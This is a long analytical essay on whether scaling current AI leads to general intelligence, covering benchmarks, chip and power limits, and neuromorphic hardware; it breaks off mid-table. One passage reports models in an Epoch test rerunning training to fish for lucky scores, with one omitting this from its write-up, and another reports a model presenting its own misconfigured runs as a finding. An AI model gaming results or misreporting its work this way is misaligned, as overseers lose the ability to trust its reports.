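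Companies may freeze a model's weights after training partly for business reasons. Good notes and a long context are arguably enough for most jobs, and companies release new models every few months, so they can add new knowledge to the weights in batches. Separate weights for every customer would also be expensive, because a chip could no longer fetch one set of weights from memory and use it for many customers at once.

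ARC-AGI-3 uses small games without instructions to test how well a model learns within one session. The player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things, and the score depends on how many actions this takes compared with a person. MINT's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol went from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games when a new test set-up kept the model's private reasoning and summarised old material. The official set-up had deleted that reasoning after every action and eventually deleted older actions too, so much of the model's apparent inability to learn was a lack of memory.

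OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives that newer model's score as 99.9%. The software company MindStudio points out that Astra kept its reasoning between steps, while the older models in OpenAI's comparison didn't. It adds that the team behind the test doesn't regard a near-perfect score as proof of general intelligence. The gain is large even compared with 38.3%, although the two scores may not cover the same games. Models have also improved quickly at Slay the Spire, a difficult strategy game. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that in six months the best ones went from struggling to winning over 90% of games at the basic difficulty.

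The gap has narrowed a lot for work within a single session. These tests provide little evidence about the ability to build up expertise over months, which Byrnes thinks is missing.

### Learning from few examples

Models also need far more data than people do. *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling*, a November 2025 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the example of AlphaStar, a DeepMind program that plays the video game StarCraft II. AlphaStar first studied human games and then, by the post's count, played against itself for 60,000 years. A professional who played 16 hours a day from birth to age 35 would have 23 years of practice, less than 1/2,500 as much.

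The gap in language is at least as wide. A child hears perhaps 100 million words before the teenage years, while DeepMind's Chinchilla trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, about 14,000 times as many. Bigger models learn more from the same text, but size alone won't close this gap. According to the scaling law fitted by Chinchilla's developers, even an infinitely large model would need about 320 billion tokens to match Chinchilla, less than a fivefold reduction.

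A larger transformer may not need to learn from as little data as a person does. A company can train a model once and then run many copies of it, and a trained model can often pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt. People also start with whatever evolution has built into the brain.

The forum post has a better argument about skills that leave few records. Therapy sessions and important negotiations are private, and there may be no videos of someone using an obscure factory tool. If a model needs thousands of times as many examples as a person, it will never have enough. But the post also says that no language model had produced a correct and novel idea in any academic field, and cites this as evidence that scaling barely improves *generalisation*, the ability to handle cases unlike the training data. The mathematical proofs of 2026 are a strong counterexample.

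Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, also thinks generalisation is the main problem. In a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he compared two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours and becomes the best in the world at contests, while the other practises for 100 hours, also does well, and probably has the better career. Sutskever thinks models are like the first student, only more extreme, because developers train them on so many contest-like problems that their skill on tests carries over to ordinary work less well than a person's would.

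### Physical skill

Under definitions of AGI that include physical work, a system also has to cook, repair machines and move around unfamiliar buildings. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who left Meta at the end of 2025 to start a company, argues that language models won't get there because text leaves out most of what people know about the physical world. By the age of four, a child has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the eyes send the brain about 2 million bytes a second, the total is

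16,000 × 3,600 × 2 million ≈ 10¹⁴ bytes,

roughly as much data as all the text used to train a large language model. LeCun wants to build *world models*, which learn from video and other sensory data to predict what an action will lead to. They would predict the important features of a scene and ignore details that nobody could predict, such as the exact movement of every leaf.

Training on more text doesn't obviously shrink this gap in physical skills, and a proof about prime numbers isn't evidence about it either way. Huge quantities of text were already on the internet, while robot developers have to collect much of their data themselves or generate it in simulations. Driverless taxis now carry passengers in several cities, but only in approved areas and with staff who can help remotely. The gap is a serious objection to the idea that larger language models will do physical work, but it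 matters less if AGI means only cognitive work.

### Open-ended work

Many office tasks have no clear right answer, and several tests in 2026 measured how well models handle them. In October, Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics, planning research and writing short articles. Its staff graded the results by the standards they apply to one another's work, and a score of 100% would mean Epoch could hand the task over to the model. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best two models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%, and that Epoch would have rejected or sent back every piece of work.

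The models did better on well-defined tasks such as coding than on tasks that required judgement. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models, it gave them too few tokens, and 22% of the runs ended without an answer. It then presented these failures as a major finding about those models.

In November, Hong (2026) reported on newer models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two are about equal on Epoch's combined index of benchmarks. Again, no model met the standard for an employee on any task, but two Claude models met the standard Epoch would expect of a contractor on one task, analysing a data centre. In research tasks, models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people.

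If the two rounds are comparable, Anthropic's best model gained 17 points in a few weeks while OpenAI's gained nothing. Epoch also drops tasks once models can do them, which holds the average down. It removed a simple chart-making task from the October round because Fable 5.1 usually gets it right the first time, and Epoch now partly automates that work.

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) describe a separate Epoch test of whether models can invent a training method. They chose a recent human invention, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. They picked two models that had never seen it, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5. Each got 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access, and had to invent a method that beat a strong existing one.

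Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement on a generous reading, but it slowed training, and for the same running time the figure was 15%. The method also seemed to copy earlier ones. Fable 5's method gave no real improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs to raise their scores through lucky results, which Fable 5 described as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Sol didn't mention the repeats in its write-up. Two newer models that had probably seen the SDPO paper did better but still didn't match SDPO's improvement, so carrying out a known idea was difficult too.

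This test is demanding because researchers published SDPO after it had worked, and many human attempts with the same budget would also have failed. Owen and Bye add that current models do far better than models from a year earlier would have.

Kirgis et al. reached a similar result in July in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave agents two research questions that other scientists had studied but not yet published, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. The agents did all the engineering, but the original scientists reviewed and rejected both resulting papers. When Kirgis et al. tried a second model with different agent software, it failed in the same ways. Two questions make a very small sample, but the AI company Prime Intellect found something similar in its own experiment. None of its agents produced a fundamentally new method, though some models were much better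 than others at choosing experiments and interpreting noisy results.

Ethan Mollick, a professor who writes about using AI, gives a more favourable account in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026). He defines AGI as matching most human experts at most intellectual tasks one can do with a computer, and by that limited definition he calls Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI. Fable 5.2 still falls well behind people in parts of many tasks, but its weaknesses are no longer simple errors and are harder to describe.

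### A proof and a poll

Iris van Rooij and colleagues claimed a much more general limit in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024). They imagine an engineer who can collect examples of how people behave in various situations and must then find a program, no bigger than a set size, that behaves like a person slightly more often than chance. They prove that a method that could always do this in a reasonable time could also solve NP-hard problems quickly, which almost all complexity theorists think is impossible.

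Michael Guerzhoy objected later that year that the proof makes an unjustified assumption about the data. The proof requires a method that works for any possible pattern of situations and behaviour, including patterns designed to hide a hard mathematical problem. Real human behaviour may have regularities that make it much easier to learn, and neural networks may be good at finding them. The objection seems right. Language models already predict human writing far better than chance, and the theorem gives no reason why their progress should stop at any particular point.

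A survey of researchers gives critics of scaling more support. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, published it in March 2025 in a report on the future of AI research. Of the 475 respondents, about two-thirds of whom were academics, 76% said that "scaling up current AI approaches" to yield AGI was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to succeed.

The respondents chose to take part, so they may not represent the whole field. The survey's wording also doesn't distinguish scaling text prediction alone from scaling it together with reinforcement learning, tools and long reasoning. And the survey came out before the breakthroughs of 2026, which AI researchers in general had expected much later. It is good evidence that most of these specialists doubted scaling in early 2025, but weak evidence about whether they were right.

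### Would laboratories find a missing idea?

People who expect AGI soon often reply to critics that even if something is missing, the laboratories would find it quickly. Companies concentrate on scaling because it still improves their models. If it stopped working, thousands of researchers with enormous computing resources would start looking for alternatives at the same time. Something like this has already happened on a small scale, when developers turned to reinforcement learning and longer reasoning as the gains from pretraining became more expensive.

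Gary Marcus has long argued for combining neural networks with the explicit rules and symbols of older AI, and he thinks this has partly happened. In 2025 he pointed out that the leading models did much better when they could write and run computer code, which he described as a vindication of the hybrid approach. Pairing a model with a proof checker such as Lean is another example of that approach. Marcus still thinks the models lack a reliable internal picture of the world.

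AI may also speed up the search. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR estimates Anthropic's rate of progress has doubled, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that METR found no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration.

But faster engineering doesn't necessarily produce new ideas, and the tests by Epoch AI and Prime Intellect suggest that agents are still much better at engineering than at coming up with ideas. Agents could help by testing people's ideas more quickly, though nobody can say how many ideas will be needed. Researchers have been looking for years for the pieces that Sutskever and LeCun describe. In 2025, Sutskever estimated that a system able to learn as well as a person was 5 to 20 years away.

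## How much further can compute and data grow?

More scale might fix some of the transformer's weaknesses, but only if developers can keep adding it. Tim Dettmers, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University and the Allen Institute for AI, thinks they are close to the limit. His December 2025 essay, *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, is about chips, memory and cost. Its case doesn't depend on his 2015 estimate of the brain's computing power, so it would apply even if AGI needed nothing brain-like.

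### From wires to a deadline

Dettmers argues that useful computation requires bringing distant information to one place and combining it there. Smaller transistors make the combining much more efficient, but they help less with the moving, because signals still have to cross the chip. In his example, a processor's cache levels all use the same kind of memory, but the bigger ones are slower because they sit farther from the arithmetic units. Memory now takes up most of a chip's area. He writes that a manufacturer could easily build a chip that does 10 quintillion operations a second, but no memory could supply it with data fast enough.

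He says the difficulty of moving data grows with the square of the distance, and the delay along a plain wire does grow that way. Engineers put amplifiers along long wires, which brings the growth much closer to linear, but his broader point still holds.

Dettmers thinks the transformer suits these constraints well. Its ordinary layers combine information that is already in one place, and attention gathers information from farther away. He thinks it does both in about the simplest possible way, which makes it "close to physically optimal", and he expects research on better ways of gathering information to bring diminishing returns.

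He then argues that steady progress in any field needs exponentially growing resources. Physicists spend billions on larger experiments and learn less from each, and new ideas in a mature field mostly refine old ones. The scaling law for language models shows the same diminishing returns.

Dettmers says that for years GPUs improved fast enough to cancel this out, so developers got steady progress from roughly steady increases in spending. But he thinks GPU performance per dollar peaked around 2018 and has since depended on one-off features. He lists 16-bit numbers, Tensor Cores (circuits that multiply small blocks of numbers at once), high-bandwidth memory, a unit that moves blocks of data, then 8-bit and 4-bit numbers. Designers can't keep halving the length of a number for long. The remaining gains come from arranging GPUs better within racks and data centres, and he expects those to run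 out in 2026 or 2027, after which progress will require exponentially more spending. He concludes that there are "maybe one, maybe two more years of scaling left".

Dettmers's argument is weakest in its last step, where he infers from exponential costs when scaling will end. That date also depends on how fast money, chips and electricity can grow and when their growth stops, and he gives no figures for any of these. Most of the limits he describes are on what people will pay. Physics doesn't stop a company from buying ten times as many GPUs, though he calls further scaling "physically infeasible".

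Dettmers's title also depends on a strict definition of AGI, which requires a system to do physical as well as cognitive work. He says the main obstacle to physical work is that data for training robots is too expensive to collect. Better chips wouldn't solve that problem, and a machine could still do cognitive work without them, even on worse chips.

### Have GPUs stopped improving?

Epoch AI tested the claim about GPUs fairly directly by dividing the computing performance of the AI chips sold in each quarter from 2023 to 2025 by what buyers paid for them. After inflation, performance per dollar grew by about 49% a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. It grew by only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did in 2016 and has about 200 times the performance,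 so it provides 37 times the performance per dollar.

The measure multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in each number, so a chip that does twice as many operations on numbers half as long gets the same score. Switching to shorter numbers, one of the tricks that Dettmers thinks designers have used up, therefore doesn't count as progress. But the measure uses peak arithmetic speed and leaves out memory and the links between chips, where Dettmers sees the problem. It also prices Google's and Amazon's chips at roughly what they cost to make, which makes their performance per dollar look better. Taken on their own, Nvidia's chips have improved more slowly. Their performance per dollar in Epoch AI's data rose about 3.6-fold from the A100 of 2020 to the GB300 of 2025, or 29% a year.

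Another comparison accounts for memory and communication. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (November 2026) reports that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its capacity for 8-bit arithmetic grew 2.6-fold. Recent hardware has therefore improved more at running agents, which depends heavily on moving data, than its arithmetic speed suggests.

Energy efficiency has also kept rising. Rahman's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* found that the efficiency of the leading chips doubled every two years in the period before Blackwell. For later years, Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) gives the power capacity of OpenAI's data centres and estimates their computing power. Dividing the computing power by the power capacity gives the equivalent of about 500,000 H100s per gigawatt at the end of 2023 and 900,000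 at the end of 2025, an improvement of 34% a year.

So GPUs did not peak in 2018. Dettmers could reply that Blackwell is the last batch of one-off features. But some of the features on his list predate the peak he claims. Nvidia's V100, from 2017, already had 16-bit arithmetic, Tensor Cores and high-bandwidth memory. A long series of one-off features looks much like steady progress, and the disagreement is about whether the series has ended. His case is strongest for low-precision number formats, because there is little left below four bits.

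He is also right that chips alone can't sustain the growth in training. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated in November, puts the main trends side by side:

| Quantity | Growth per year |
|---|---:|
| Compute used to train leading language models, since 2020 | 5× |
| Cost of training | 3.5× |
| Computing power of AI chips sold, since 2024 | 2.5× |
| Chip performance per dollar, since 2023 | 1.49× |

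Chips improve by 49% a year, so they take about four years to improve as much as training compute grows in one. Developers have covered most of the difference by spending more. Dettmers is therefore wrong that costs rose only gradually in the past, but the faster rise makes the present trend look more fragile, because companies can't multiply their spending by 3.5 every year indefinitely.

Better software can partly make up for limits on compute. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of reaching a given score on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering fell by a factor of about 5 to 10 each year. Better chips can account for only a small part of that fall. The rest came from more efficient models and competition between sellers, which suggests that recent transformers were still far from optimal in practice, whether or not their basic design is. But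 the paper also found that much of the progress on advanced benchmarks was possible only with models that cost more to run, so the price of using the best available model hasn't fallen as quickly.

### Fu's reply

A week after Dettmers's essay, Dan Fu, of the University of California San Diego and the company Together AI, published a response, *Yes, AGI Can Happen*, which Together AI's *Research POV* (2025) summarises. Fu accepts the physical constraints but thinks today's systems are far from reaching them. Training runs such as those for DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 often use only about 20% of their chips' arithmetic capacity, and running models for users often uses less than 10%. He expects better software, designed together with the hardware, and training with 4-bit numbers to make the next tenfold gain possible.

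That is a lot of unused capacity, but using it would give only a one-time gain. Raising utilization from 20% to 40% would double the useful computation, and training compute has doubled every five months. Even full utilization would give only a fivefold increase, equal to one year's growth. Chips are also sometimes idle because they are waiting for data, which is the problem Dettmers raises. The two researchers disagree about how much of that waiting better software can remove.

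Fu also argues that models are a lagging indicator, because a company has to build a cluster, train a model on it and test the model before anyone outside can judge the result. A forum post, *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws*, estimates that the first models that were both notably larger than the original GPT-4 and built with up-to-date methods appeared only in late 2025, and were probably Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. It suggests that developers chose the size of these models to suit 2024 clusters of about 100,000 H100s. If so, Dettmers was judging 2024's hardware when he said that same winter that Gemini might signal a plateau.

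He did have some evidence from 2025. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, notes that xAI pretrained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, but reviewers didn't find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5. Some suspected that xAI lacked its competitors' improvements in training methods.

Evidence from the following year favours Fu's view. According to Epoch AI, the largest AI data centre had the equivalent of 370,000 H100s when Dettmers published his essay. By November 2026 the largest was SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, with the equivalent of 1.5 million. The best score on Epoch AI's combined index of benchmarks has risen by a steady 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. The autumn's mathematical breakthroughs also strongly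 suggest that progress has not plateaued.

It is unclear how much of this progress came from larger clusters, because developers rarely publish the compute they used. The largest known training run in Epoch AI's list is still Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning also improved at the same time as the hardware. The 2026 results are therefore clearer evidence against Dettmers's prediction of a plateau than for Fu's explanation of why there wouldn't be one.

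Dettmers and Fu are closer on practical matters than the titles of their essays suggest. In The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026), recorded after both essays, they agreed that AI's impact depends on whether it is useful and how widely it spreads. Both also think people should already be using agents. Dettmers published a guide to them in January, *Use Agents or Be Left Behind?*, although he reported in it that his own email agent was slower than using Gmail well. He also shares some of Fu's optimism about software. In his December essay, he says that better software would let small operators run a model with 300 billion weights as efficiently as the leading companies run theirs.

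### The limits of a single training run

More chips speed up training only if they can work together. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024) calculated in *Data movement limits to frontier model training* how large a three-month run can get before moving data wastes too much of the hardware. A developer can divide the work in four ways: giving different text to different GPUs, splitting each layer across GPUs, putting different layers on different GPUs, or, in models that use only some of their weights for each token, putting different groups of weights on different GPUs.

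Dividing the text is the most familiar method. A developer runs many copies of the model, each on its own GPU or group of GPUs, and gives each copy part of a *batch* of text. Each copy works out how its part of the batch should change the weights, and the copies then combine their results before starting the next batch. Whatever the number of copies, each one has to receive about two numbers for every weight in the model. But the more copies there are, the less text each has to process, and so the less arithmetic it does between exchanges. Training takes about six operations per weight for each token, so a copy that gets t tokens does

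6 × t ÷ 2 = 3t operations for each number it receives.

If an H100's network link delivers 50 gigabytes a second, the chip receives 25 billion 16-bit numbers a second. To run at its peak of 989 trillion operations a second, it needs about 40,000 operations per number received, so each copy of the model must process about 13,000 tokens per batch. A batch of 60 million tokens would then support about 4,500 copies before the network became the bottleneck. Spreading each copy over more GPUs raises the total number of GPUs that can be used, but it creates new traffic within and between layers. Bigger batches would also help, up to the point where adding text to a batch barely improves what the model learns.

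Latency, the delay before a message arrives, sets a harder limit. Each batch has to finish before the next begins, and the layers within a batch have to run in order. Suppose a very large run needed 100 million batches and the model had 500 layers. Each batch goes forward and back through the layers, so the run would have 100 billion steps that can't overlap. Finishing in three months would allow 78 microseconds for each step. A message between GPUs takes several microseconds, and a layer may need several messages, so as runs grow there eventually isn't enough time, however many GPUs the developer buys.

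Erdil and Schneider-Joseph found that, with 2024 hardware, training efficiency starts to fall at about 10²⁸ operations. Specialised high-speed links could raise that threshold to about 10³⁰, but at about 10³¹ a run can no longer be completed within three months. The table compares these thresholds with actual and planned hardware. The figures for the two data centres assume a three-month run at 40% of peak speed, and the dates for the thresholds assume that training compute grows fivefold a year from Grok 4.

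| Training run | Operations | Date |
|---|---:|---|
| Grok 4, the largest known | 5 × 10²⁶ | July 2025 |
| What Colossus 2 could do | 5 × 10²⁷ | November 2026 |
| What Meta's planned Hyperion site could do | 1.1 × 10²⁸ | January 2028 |
| Efficiency starts to fall | 10²⁸ | Mid-2027 |
| The same, with the best links | 10³⁰ | 2030 |
| Impossible in three months | 10³¹ | 2031 |

The first threshold falls within Dettmers's deadline, so data movement may well start to reduce efficiency about when he says it will. However, runs can keep growing past that threshold, with more of their hardware wasted, until they reach the wall at a thousand times that size.

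Erdil and Schneider-Joseph describe their estimates as optimistic because their model leaves out some of the data traffic in a real transformer. They think better links between chips could raise the limits by no more than a factor of 100. After that, developers would need to make much larger batches work or build models with fewer, wider layers, and neither may be easy. But the calculation covers one tightly connected training run. Reinforcement learning is easier to spread out, because thousands of GPUs can attempt problems separately and exchange data only when they finish.

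### Power, chips and money

In July 2026, AI was drawing tens of gigawatts worldwide, about as much as New York state, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Data centre capacity is still growing quickly. SemiAnalysis counted 60 gigawatts of data centres under construction in October and expected 50 gigawatts to open in 2027. It was less sure about 2028, and called a prolonged freeze on permits in Texas the biggest risk to construction in the United States.

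A single training run would reach the limit on power sooner than the industry as a whole. If compute per run grows fivefold each year while chips become 40% more efficient, the power needed for a three-month run grows about 3.6-fold each year. A run that needed 1 gigawatt in 2026 would need 13 gigawatts in 2028 and 46 in 2029. That last figure is nearly as much as SemiAnalysis expects the world to add in 2027. Epoch AI says the current trends "appear set to continue through 2030", but on these figures that would require either much larger gains in efficiency or runs spread over many sites and many more months.

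Chip supply is growing more slowly than training compute. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they aren't statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's Rubin chips ship in large numbers.

The leading companies' compute has grown faster than the world's supply because they have taken a larger share of it. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If they quadruple their compute each year while the world's total triples, their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. They could then take little more from other buyers, and their compute could grow only as fast as chip production.

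Shortages have already appeared. The price of renting a GPU rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026, so renters got less performance per dollar that spring even though the chips were improving. Mantell and Stewart cite an estimate that the supply of tokens is growing three- to fourfold a year and demand about tenfold. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* predicts that the best models will become more expensive and that everyday users will move to smaller ones, which should soon match today's best models.

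Money may be the tightest constraint. Capital spending on AI is approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of world output and about 3% of US GDP. In June, Epoch AI projected that spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. Once the leading companies can no longer take compute from others, fourfold annual growth in compute would require total spending to more than double every year. Epoch AI thinks this is feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth.

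So far, revenue from customers has sustained the investment. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue rose from $30 billion to $105 billion between January and August. Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023. You and Bye point out that if revenue kept tripling each year, it would equal the world economy in about six years. Growth will therefore have to slow before then unless AI transforms the economy.

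Even if spending stopped growing, companies would still add new chips every year, the chips would still improve, and researchers could still find better ways to use them. But training compute is very unlikely to keep growing fivefold a year far beyond the end of the decade unless AI brings in enough revenue to pay for it.

### Running out of text

Larger models also need more data. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that the stock of public text written by people, adjusted for quality, was about 300 trillion tokens, with a plausible range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. It expected developers to use all of it sometime between 2026 and 2032.

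The Chinchilla recipe uses about 20 training tokens for each weight. At that ratio, a run of 10²⁸ operations would train a model of 9 trillion weights on about 180 trillion tokens, more than half of the estimated stock of public text. A run of 10³⁰ operations would need 1,800 trillion tokens, six times the stock. Public text therefore becomes scarce at about the same size of run at which data movement starts to waste hardware. Models that use only some of their weights for each token tend to need even more text.

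Developers can work around a shortage of human-written text by reusing good text a few times with little loss, adding images and video, or having models write new training material. In mathematics and programming, where answers are easier to check, reinforcement learning can also replace much of the text. The shortage would therefore probably slow progress most in fields where answers are hard to check, which is also where models are weakest now.

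### How the forecasts have fared

Dettmers had predicted an early end to scaling before. His claim that AGI is physically impossible on classical computers comes from a comment he posted in an online thread of AGI forecasts while he was a PhD student at the University of Washington. In it, he describes his 2015 essay as five years old, which dates the comment to 2020. He cited the size of atoms, the heat a surface can give off, errors in printing ever smaller circuits, the speed of light, and the slow improvement of on-chip memory. He expected chips to hit all these limits "within a couple of years", after which models would not improve much further. He thought two more orders of magnitude of capability were realistic and anything beyond that "wishful thinking".

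Dettmers was clearly wrong about the timing. Models improved enormously after 2022, and Epoch AI finds that the compute used to train leading language models has grown about 10,000-fold (four orders of magnitude) since 2020. On a generous reading, that growth is just within his forecast, because he allowed one or two more orders of magnitude for networks that scale better, such as those that use only some of their weights at a time. His expectations for individual chips have held up better. A Rubin GPU does about 13 times as many 16-bit operations a second as the A100 of 2020, little more than one order of magnitude in six years. He mainly underestimated how many chips companies would buy and connect. In 2020 he warned that doubling the number of GPUs sometimes doubled the training time.

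Nobody can yet test the claim that AGI is impossible on classical computers. Dettmers used a strict definition, under which an AGI makes no "silly" mistakes, and today's models still make some. He accepted a much more optimistic forecast under a looser definition, which requires only that a system solve problems better than people on average. The impossibility claim has still lost much of its support, because it relied on limits that were supposed to stop progress years ago.

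The December 2025 forecast of "maybe one, maybe two" years runs to the end of 2027 at the latest. The one-year version has failed, since computing capacity, spending and benchmark scores all kept rising throughout 2026. The two-year version is still possible, and there are some signs that construction is slowing. If the record for the largest data centre kept doubling every seven months, it would go from 1.5 million H100 equivalents in November 2026 to about 6 million in January 2028. The largest site that Epoch AI lists for that date is Meta's Hyperion, at 3.7 million, which would mean a doubling time of about 11 months. Companies may announce or enlarge other sites before then, but a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, so most of the capacity for early 2028 should already be under construction.

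## Would brain-like hardware change the answer?

If ordinary chips become too hard to improve, a different kind of chip might replace them. Peddie (2026) reports in *Intel's Tan looks past CPUs and GPUs* that Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, wants to spend the next 10 to 15 years building a new architecture, possibly a neuromorphic one modelled on the brain. Mishra's preprint already contains a specification for such a machine.

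### Mishra's proposed machine

The design has at least ten layers of neuromorphic circuits, one on top of another. Each layer stores the strengths of its connections as analogue quantities, right beside the circuits that use them, and there is no central clock. Long-distance spikes travel as light, through channels that each carry at least 100 wavelengths. The first version would have a billion neurons, handle 10¹⁴ synaptic events a second at no more than 5 picojoules (pJ) each, and draw at most 500 watts. Those targets fit together:

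10¹⁴ per second × 5 pJ = 500 watts

The power target is higher than it needs to be, though. Mishra gives the machine 10¹³ connections, so it would reach 10¹⁴ events a second only if every neuron fired ten times a second. If each neuron fired once a second, the rate used in the preprint's bandwidth calculation, the machine would need 50 watts.

The 5 pJ figure is also not far from what exists, since the preprint lists Intel's flat Loihi 2 chip at about 10 pJ. But 5 pJ is about seven times what an H100 uses for one arithmetic operation, so the saving would come from avoiding trips to separate memory, which use about 640 pJ each.

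Mishra says that stacking would overcome the wiring barrier by restoring the bisection bandwidth of a three-dimensional network. Ten layers would restore only a small part of that bandwidth. If k layers share N neurons, a cut through the middle crosses about √(k × N) of them, so with ten layers it crosses about three times as many neurons as on a flat chip. In a full cube of a billion neurons, it would cross 32 times as many, but the cube would need 1,000 layers.

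The memory-bandwidth barrier comes from reading and updating connection strengths after a spike arrives, so storing those strengths locally helps. The preprint instead relies on optical links to address the barrier, because one light signal can reach many places at once, but this doesn't make reading or updating the strengths any easier.

Light could still save energy in carrying messages. Mishra puts optical switching at 1 to 10 femtojoules per bit. If each event needed its own 40-bit message, switching would take between 4 and 40 watts. A complete link also needs a laser and a conversion from electricity to light and back, which today takes roughly a picojoule per bit or more. That would raise the total to at least 4,000 watts. The machine could stay within its power budget by sending one message to each group of 50 targets and splitting it electronically on arrival, which would take about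 80 watts.

Nobody has built anything like this. Mishra calls the design speculative and lists cooling, manufacturing more than ten layers, and combining optics with electronics at large scale as unsolved problems. Adding layers would make each one smaller but the stack harder to cool. If each connection strength took up 0.01 square micrometres, roughly half the area of one bit of the densest SRAM, ten layers would need 10,000 square millimetres each. That is about 12 times the area of the largest chip that standard equipment can print in one piece, though 500 watts of heat would be easy to remove over that area. With 100 layers, each would be close to the size of a large GPU, but heat from the middle layers would have a long way to travel.

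Mishra also identifies optical memory as the main gap in photonic computing. The hybrid machine doesn't need it, because it stores its connection strengths in electronic circuits, but it has to convert every long-distance spike to light and back.

### What neuromorphic machines can do so far

Existing neuromorphic machines save energy mainly by putting processors to sleep until a spike arrives and by keeping information close to where they use it, as Oliver Rhodes of the University of Manchester explains in an interview with Scallan (2026), *Rebuilding the brain with neuromorphic computing*. Rhodes adds that keeping memory local restricts which algorithms the hardware can run.

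The largest systems already have as many neurons as Mishra's first target. Intel's Hala Point, announced in 2024, has 1.15 billion in a box the size of a microwave oven. Zhejiang University in China followed in 2025 with Darwin Monkey, which has more than 2 billion. SpiNNaker2, like the original SpiNNaker, runs its neurons as software. *The SpiNNaker2 chip* (Scholze, Partzsch and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 150,000 neurons per chip, and an installation in Dresden has about 35,000 chips. SpiNNaker2's power use in the table assumes 390 milliwatts per chip. *The Potential Impact of Neuromorphic Computing on Radio Telescope Observatories* (2026) uses this figure, which comes from a language-modelling test.

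| Machine | Chips | Neurons | Synapses | Power |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Hala Point | 1,152 | 1.15 billion | 128 billion | Up to 2,600 W |
| Darwin Monkey | 960 | Over 2 billion | Over 100 billion | About 2,000 W |
| SpiNNaker2, Dresden | 35,000 | About 5 billion | Depends on the program | About 14,000 W, chips only |
| Mishra's first target | One stack | 1 billion | 10 trillion | Up to 500 W |

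Neuromorphic computers have far fewer synapses per neuron than the human brain. Hala Point has about 110 and Darwin Monkey about 50, while the brain has a few thousand. *Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2* (2025) shows how much real wiring reduces the number of neurons a chip can hold. Simulating the fruit fly's roughly 140,000 neurons took 12 chips, or about 12,000 neurons per chip, although a Loihi 2 can hold a million neurons when they have few connections.

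Hala Point trades capacity for speed, as Cerebras's wafers do. According to wallstreet-online's *Intel Builds World's Largest Neuromorphic System to Enable More Sustainable AI*, its memory bandwidth is 16 petabytes per second, over three times what Mishra calculates for a whole brain. But it would take nearly 800 Hala Points to hold 10¹⁴ synapses.

None of these machines has matched GPUs on a leading AI task. Scholze and colleagues, who build neuromorphic chips, say demonstrations still lag behind mainstream AI. On conventional neural networks with 8-bit numbers, SpiNNaker2 performs up to 2.7 trillion operations a second per watt, about the same as an H100 at its peak. That is respectable for a chip made with much older manufacturing technology, but it isn't an efficiency advantage like the brain's.

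The most impressive results come from small tasks. In *All On-Board* (2026), a Loihi 2 chip learned to balance a simulated pole on a moving cart and was more than 1,000 times as energy-efficient as a conventional processor. A GPU used about 1,000 times as much energy as the Loihi 2, but the problem is so small that nearly all of the GPU sits idle while solving it.

The comparison changes when a GPU processes many samples at once. *Eventprop training for efficient neuromorphic applications* (2025) found that, on another small task, this cut the GPU's energy use per sample by up to a factor of 20, though each answer took longer.

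Abreu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2*, found the same pattern with language. They adapted a 370-million-weight model that replaces multiplication with addition and keeps a running summary of the text instead of using attention. They ran one block on a Loihi 2 and estimated the whole model's performance.

| Same language model | Loihi 2 (estimated) | H100 |
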